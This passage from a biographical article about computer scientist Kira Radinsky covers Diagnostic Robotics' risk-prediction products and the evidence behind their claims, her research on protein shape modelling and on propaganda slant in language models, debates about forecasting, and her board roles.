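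benefit = P(hospital stay | usual care) − P(hospital stay | extra care)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra care lowers a very sick patient's risk of a hospital stay from 60% to 57% and a moderately sick patient's from 30% to 15%. Calling 100 very sick patients would prevent 3 stays, and calling 100 moderately sick patients would prevent 15. A system that ranked patients by risk alone would choose the very sick patients and prevent fewer stays. Radinsky gave a similar example of a patient for whom repeated messages about diet would be pointless and drug treatment would be a better investment.

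This is a better aim than predicting illness, but a harder one, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the nurse's call. The company has to estimate the difference by comparing patients who received extra care with similar patients who did not, ideally after assigning them at random. If the nurses had mostly called people who were already likely to follow advice, the calls would look more effective than they were.

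### Evidence from Diagnostic Robotics

On its *Predict risk. Prevent it* page, Diagnostic Robotics reports an AUC of 0.87 for predicting an emergency department visit within 90 days, 0.84 for hospital admission and 0.81 for readmission within 30 days of discharge. It also says its forecasts of a member's costs over the next year are off by 21% on average.

These figures are respectable if they hold up, but a model with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 insured people will go to an emergency department. Under common statistical assumptions, a model with an AUC of 0.87 could flag 126 people, including 31 of those 50. The other 95 would not have gone. That may be acceptable if an alert leads to a phone call, since an unnecessary call takes only a few minutes, but it would be much less acceptable if an alert led to an invasive test.

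AUC also doesn't measure whether the care that follows helps patients. The company reports a 35% fall in avoidable emergency visits among the patients it flagged, a 22% fall in readmissions and an average return of six dollars for every dollar spent in the first year. Diagnostic Robotics' *More time for your care teams. Better care for your patients* adds a 25% reduction in inpatient visits at Elevance, an American insurer. Neither page explains how the company calculated these results or what it compared them with. People often come to a program's attention during a bad period, and many would have improved anyway, so a simple comparison of visits before and after would include improvement that the program didn't cause.

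The most specific case is Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Rhode Island, an insurer that used the heart-failure product and worked with Diagnostic Robotics on a cost analysis. The software chose members using insurance claims, medical records and emergency visits, rather than simply picking those whose care was already expensive. Elsewhere the company advertises savings of $1,600 per member per month for the same insurer, or $19,200 a year. If that figure comes from the heart-failure program, it is surprisingly high for people who were not chosen for their existing costs. The company values avoidable hospital and emergency care at only $120 to $400 per member per month, although that range covers whole populations, most of whom don't have heart failure.

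Some insurers also pay the company a share of what it saves them, according to Radinsky. That gives it a good reason to prevent hospital stays, but also a financial interest in how the savings are calculated.

Diagnostic Robotics advertises more than 12 peer-reviewed publications on its models, in journals including NEJM Catalyst, JMIR and the Lancet Digital Health, but doesn't list the papers beside that claim. Searches of PubMed, the main public index of medical research, found no evaluation of the company's products, either independent or by its own staff. PubMed doesn't cover every journal, so papers may exist elsewhere, but there is no known independent evidence that the products keep people out of hospital.

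The Mayo Clinic's support is not independent evidence either, because the clinic began as a partner on triage, invested in the company in 2022, and has an executive, John Halamka, on the board. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* mentions the Mayo triage system as a sign of progress since 2017, when a study of emergency triage for abdominal pain found only an "acceptable level of accuracy". But the review describes what the newer system is meant to do and does not test it.

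### Funding and Radinsky's roles

Diagnostic Robotics raised $24 million in November 2019 and $45 million in July 2022. Globes puts the total by then at $84 million, but CTech's *Kira Radinsky's Diagnostic Robotics raises $45 million Series B* gives around $70 million. The lower figure is probably right, since CTech describes the only other funding, in 2021, as a "small sum". Radinsky said that the 2022 round valued the company at several hundred million dollars, that its revenue was tripling every year, and that she had started raising money just as the market collapsed.

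By the time of that round, she had replaced Amir as chief executive, and he had become president. The Milken Institute's undated profile *Dr. Kira Radinsky* lists her as both chief executive and chief technology officer, so she may have held both posts at once. In late November 2026, Diagnostic Robotics' *Meet the team* page listed her as founder and chief technology officer. The chief executive was Nigel Ohrenstein, a co-founder of the American health-care company Lumeris.

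The business has changed again, and the company now calls itself a "Healthcare AI Operations Company". Diagnostic Robotics' *From global predictions to giving healthcare its time back* describes three products, of which only the first, the Predictive Engine, is mainly about forecasting. The second, Maxine, is a voice agent that calls patients to ask about their health and book appointments, in an order based partly on the predictions. The third, Ops Agents, handles routine work such as searching medical charts for diagnosis codes that affect an insurer's payments. Human coders then confirm the codes. The company also uses its risk predictions in prior authorization, where an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. A mistake there could delay someone's care, which is more serious than a wasted phone call.

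Radinsky also co-founded the biotechnology company Mana.bio in 2022. It uses machine learning and laboratory tests to design lipid nanoparticles, tiny particles of fat that carry RNA, DNA and similar drugs into cells.

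## Technion professorship, recent research and public views

Radinsky returned to the Technion as a visiting professor in January 2016, six months before eBay bought SalesPredict, and kept a position there while working at eBay and Diagnostic Robotics. According to LittleSis' *Kira Radinsky has/had a position (Visiting Professor Data Science) at Technion*, which copies her LinkedIn profile, she supervised graduate students and taught deep learning and natural language processing (analyzing human language by computer). On its news pages, the computer science faculty called her a lecturer in *What Kira Radinsky Did by 31 You Will Not do* (2018) and a visiting researcher in *The Reignite Interview Series Hosts Kira Radinsky* (2025). By September 2026 she was reportedly an associate research professor.

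Much of her recent academic work is about biology. Her papers from 2026 include one on predicting which tissues a drug will act on and another on how proteins change shape. She had tried to find new drugs before she started Diagnostic Robotics. In *An Oracle for the Digital Age*, a Technion Canada article from the Covid-19 pandemic, she said she started the company because "bringing drugs to the market takes years" and she wanted to make a difference sooner.

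### Proteins that change shape

Proteins fold into three-dimensional shapes, and many change shape as they work. In *Learning protein representations with conformational dynamics*, Kalifa, Horvitz and Radinsky (2026) asked whether a computer can predict a protein's function more accurately if it considers several of these shapes. Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who worked with Radinsky on forecasting outbreaks and riots.

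Their system is a protein language model. Such models process a chain of amino acids much as a chatbot processes text, and turn it into numbers that another program can use for predictions, such as whether two proteins will bind. Most of them use only one shape per protein. In the paper's example, an enzyme has a loop that opens to admit the molecule it acts on and then closes over it. AlphaFold, the structure-prediction program from Google DeepMind, predicts the closed loop with high confidence. A model that relied on this prediction would have no information about the open position.

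The new model, DynamicsPLM, uses a separate program to generate several plausible shapes for each protein. It describes each shape as a string of symbols, one for the local structure around each amino acid. It then gives each symbol a weight based on how often it occurs at that position:

weight of structure s at position i = (shapes with s at position i) ÷ (all shapes generated)

In a hypothetical example, if a loop is open in 7 of 10 shapes, the open structure gets a weight of 0.7 and the closed one 0.3. DynamicsPLM blends the two in those proportions, position by position, before passing the result through a network that starts from SaProt, an existing model trained on about 40 million proteins. Blending at the start lets the network still learn which structures matter. Kalifa and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that processes all ten shapes separately and averages the results,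 which they say merges the open and closed forms into one that no real protein takes. DynamicsPLM did better than simple averaging in their tests and needed less computing.

The team tested DynamicsPLM on four tasks: predicting whether two human proteins interact, whether a protein binds metal ions, which reactions an enzyme speeds up, and where in the cell a protein is located. No test protein shared more than 30% of its sequence with any training protein, so the model could not succeed just by recognizing close relatives. The team then repeated the tests on the proteins that experiments had shown to take several shapes.

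| Task | All test cases: best earlier model / DynamicsPLM | Shape-changing proteins: SaProt / DynamicsPLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protein interactions | 86.7% / 90.7% (180 cases) | 88.9% / 100% (18 cases) |
| Metal binding | 75.2% / 77.0% (665 cases) | 76.9% / 80.8% (101 cases) |
| Enzyme reactions (Fmax) | 0.882 / 0.891 (1,604 cases) | 0.858 / 0.923 (134 cases) |
| Location in the cell | 83.2% / 84.8% (2,747 cases) | 68.8% / 75.0% (16 cases) |

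The enzyme score combines precision and recall. A model can make more predictions or fewer depending on how confident it has to be, and Fmax is the best score it reaches at any cut-off:

Fmax = highest value of 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

DynamicsPLM beat all seven earlier models on every task, though by small margins. The four-point gain on interactions means about 7 more correct answers out of 180. The gain on location is smaller in percentage terms but probably more reliable, since it is about 44 proteins out of 2,747.

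The results for shape-changing proteins are much weaker evidence than they look. In the abstract, Kalifa and colleagues highlight an eleven-point margin on interactions, but this is the difference between 16 and 18 correct answers out of 18. On location, the difference is a single protein. They mark both gains as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with such small numbers. If two models disagree on only two cases, both disagreements will favour the same model half the time by chance. The significance test may have used the models' probabilities instead of their right and wrong answers. In the body of the paper, they do call these results "indicative rather than definitive", and the enzyme result, with 134 proteins, supports their idea better.

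The team also describes three pairs of proteins that DynamicsPLM classified correctly and SaProt did not. The most interesting is TMEM9 and CLCN3, because researchers reported only in 2025 that the two bind, with the help of a fatty molecule in the membranes of compartments inside the cell. DynamicsPLM gave a 72% probability that they interact. AlphaFold 3, a newer version of AlphaFold that models proteins bound together, scored the pair far below the usual threshold for an interaction, though it was right about the other two pairs. Three chosen examples can't show how often DynamicsPLM succeeds where other models fail, and the team's explanation that it recognized the right shapes is an inference.

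The method also depends on the program that generates the shapes. If that program misses the shape in which a protein functions, DynamicsPLM cannot give it any weight. For many proteins, this shape is not yet known.

### How language models describe the war in Ukraine

Radinsky has also returned to news, now studying how language models describe it. In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) asked whether chatbots reproduce propaganda about the Russia-Ukraine war even when standard accuracy checks find nothing wrong.

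Such checks can miss a lot, because two accounts can agree on the facts and still take opposite sides. If Russian troops enter a town, one report might say they "liberated" it and another that they "occupied" it, and both would be correct about who now controls it. Place names can also indicate a side. Russian officials, for example, call Bakhmut by its Soviet-era name, Artyomovsk.

Shabat and colleagues collected neutral statements in English about events in the war. They paired each with texts that told the story from the Russian and the Ukrainian side, taken from news outlets and channels on the messaging service Telegram. They then had several language models write about the events under different kinds of prompt, and measured how close in meaning each answer was to the two sides' texts. In outline, the measure is:

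lean = distance from the Ukrainian text − distance from the Russian text

On this scale, a positive number means the answer is closer to the Russian account. The researchers also sorted the answers by five features of propaganda: framing, emotional manipulation, use of credible or dubious sources, appeals to group identity, and choice of place names.

Each model had its own slant and its own mix of techniques, and both persisted when the prompt changed. Measures of factual accuracy did not detect either. If this is right, a user can't remove a model's slant by rewording the question, and a company that tests its model only for false statements will miss it.

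The main difficulty is deciding what a neutral answer would be. If one side's account of an event is more accurate, a truthful model should be closer to it, and a lean of zero would be a distortion. For example, if one side denies an attack that it carried out, an answer halfway between the two accounts would be wrong. A lean is therefore better evidence of propaganda when it comes with loaded wording or emotional appeals, which is a good reason for the second part of the analysis. The language of the question may also matter. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites the work of Shabat and colleagues, looks at differences between languages.

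The same problem affects Radinsky's early forecasting systems, which learned almost entirely from the New York Times. Pundit's causal links are those the newspaper's headline writers chose to make.

Radinsky was born in Kyiv. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she told the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist that the empathy people felt came from fear that the war would spread to them, and that "everyone will stand back".

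### Can a forecast change what happens?

Radinsky has long said that the purpose of prediction is to change the future. She told MIT Technology Review in August 2013 that she wanted to give humanity the means to "automatically anticipate, and ultimately affect, future outcomes". In 2019 she told Psychology Today, in *Can AI Predict Humanity's Future Events?*, that "the best way to predict the future is to create it".

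This aim makes forecasts harder to judge. Suppose a system issues 10 cholera alerts, and 6 outbreaks would follow if nobody acted. If aid agencies prevent 4 of them, only 2 alerts come true, and the system's precision falls from 60% to 20% because people acted on its alerts successfully. Radinsky and Horvitz avoided this problem in 2013 by testing their system on old news, since nobody had acted on its alerts.

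According to Technion Canada, Diagnostic Robotics predicted on 4 April 2020 that Covid-19 infections would rise in the Israeli towns of Migdal HaEmek, Tiberias and Ashkelon, and the government locked them down two days later after verifying the predictions. Because a lockdown is meant to prevent such a rise, case numbers from the following weeks could not settle how accurate the predictions were.

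A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a company never calls the customers its software ranks lowest, few of them will buy, and the ranking will look correct. In TED Radio Hour's *The risks of relying on AI to predict human behavior* (2026), the University of Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz raises this concern about algorithms that forecast people's lives. She told Lawfare that when we ask prophets what to do, we are "giving away our power". Véliz is talking about prediction in general, and her objection applies more strongly to some of Radinsky's projects than others. A cholera forecast does not affect a flood, but a patient or customer may get different treatment because of a score they never see.

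Radinsky also told Psychology Today that AI can predict things that have a pattern. She called it a "philosophical question" whether anything is truly random or only seems so because we lack the data to see its pattern. If everything has a pattern, she said, AI can predict the future and only needs more data. But even if nothing is random, more data may not be enough. In some systems, such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until a long-range forecast is useless. And when people can change their plans in response to a forecast, past data won't fully show what they will do next.

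### Privacy, security and education

An August 2018 headline in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz presented Radinsky as hoping to use big data to do good globally without giving up people's privacy. Those two aims can conflict in medicine. Diagnostic Robotics' endometriosis program, for example, has to search the files of many women who have not asked for a diagnosis to find the few who need one. Stricter limits on access to the files would protect more people's privacy but leave more cases undetected.

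Some of the largest claims about Radinsky come from broadcasters and concern security. Israel's Channel 13 said in February 2021 that she had helped the defence establishment "thwart terrorist attacks", according to Technion's *CS Graduate and Faculty Kira Radinsky is Considered One of the Brightest* (2021). In September 2026 the podcast IsraelTech titled its episode with her "Israel Uses AI To Predict Terrorists". Radinsky was a programmer in military intelligence from 2004 to 2007 and shared the Israel Defense Prize in 2006 and 2018, the second time for an intelligence project. But neither the prizes nor the broadcasters' descriptions show how well any system predicted attacks.

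The usual objection to predicting terrorists is that there are very few of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 people in a population of a million are planning an attack. A program that flags 9 of them and only 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand of its alerts would be correct. Each false alarm could lead to surveillance or arrest. The program might still help investigators decide where to look first, as long as they did not treat a flag as evidence of guilt.

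Radinsky works with Alma Labs, which makes a learning platform for middle schools that adjusts to each pupil and teaches them to use AI. She works there on AI literacy and on how schools should change as AI becomes able to reason and make decisions. She also discussed the future of education in the podcast interview that the Technion publicized in January 2025.

### Board seats and honours

Radinsky has a financial interest in several subjects she speaks about. Since August 2024 she has been a non-executive director of Nebius, which supplies computing infrastructure for AI and so benefits when more people use AI. Nebius reappointed her in 2026 until its 2027 annual meeting. From 2016 to 2022 she was on the board of a data science institute connected with Maccabi, one of Israel's four public health funds. During that time she co-founded Diagnostic Robotics. According to Technion Canada, all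 four funds came to use the company's system.

She has also served on HSBC's technology advisory board (2015 to 2020) and on the boards of the Israel Securities Authority (2017 to 2020) and Esh Digital Bank (2022 to 2024). Forbes put her on its 30 Under 30 list in 2015, and Lady Globes magazine named her Woman of the Year in 2016. The World Economic Forum chose her as a Young Global Leader in 2021.
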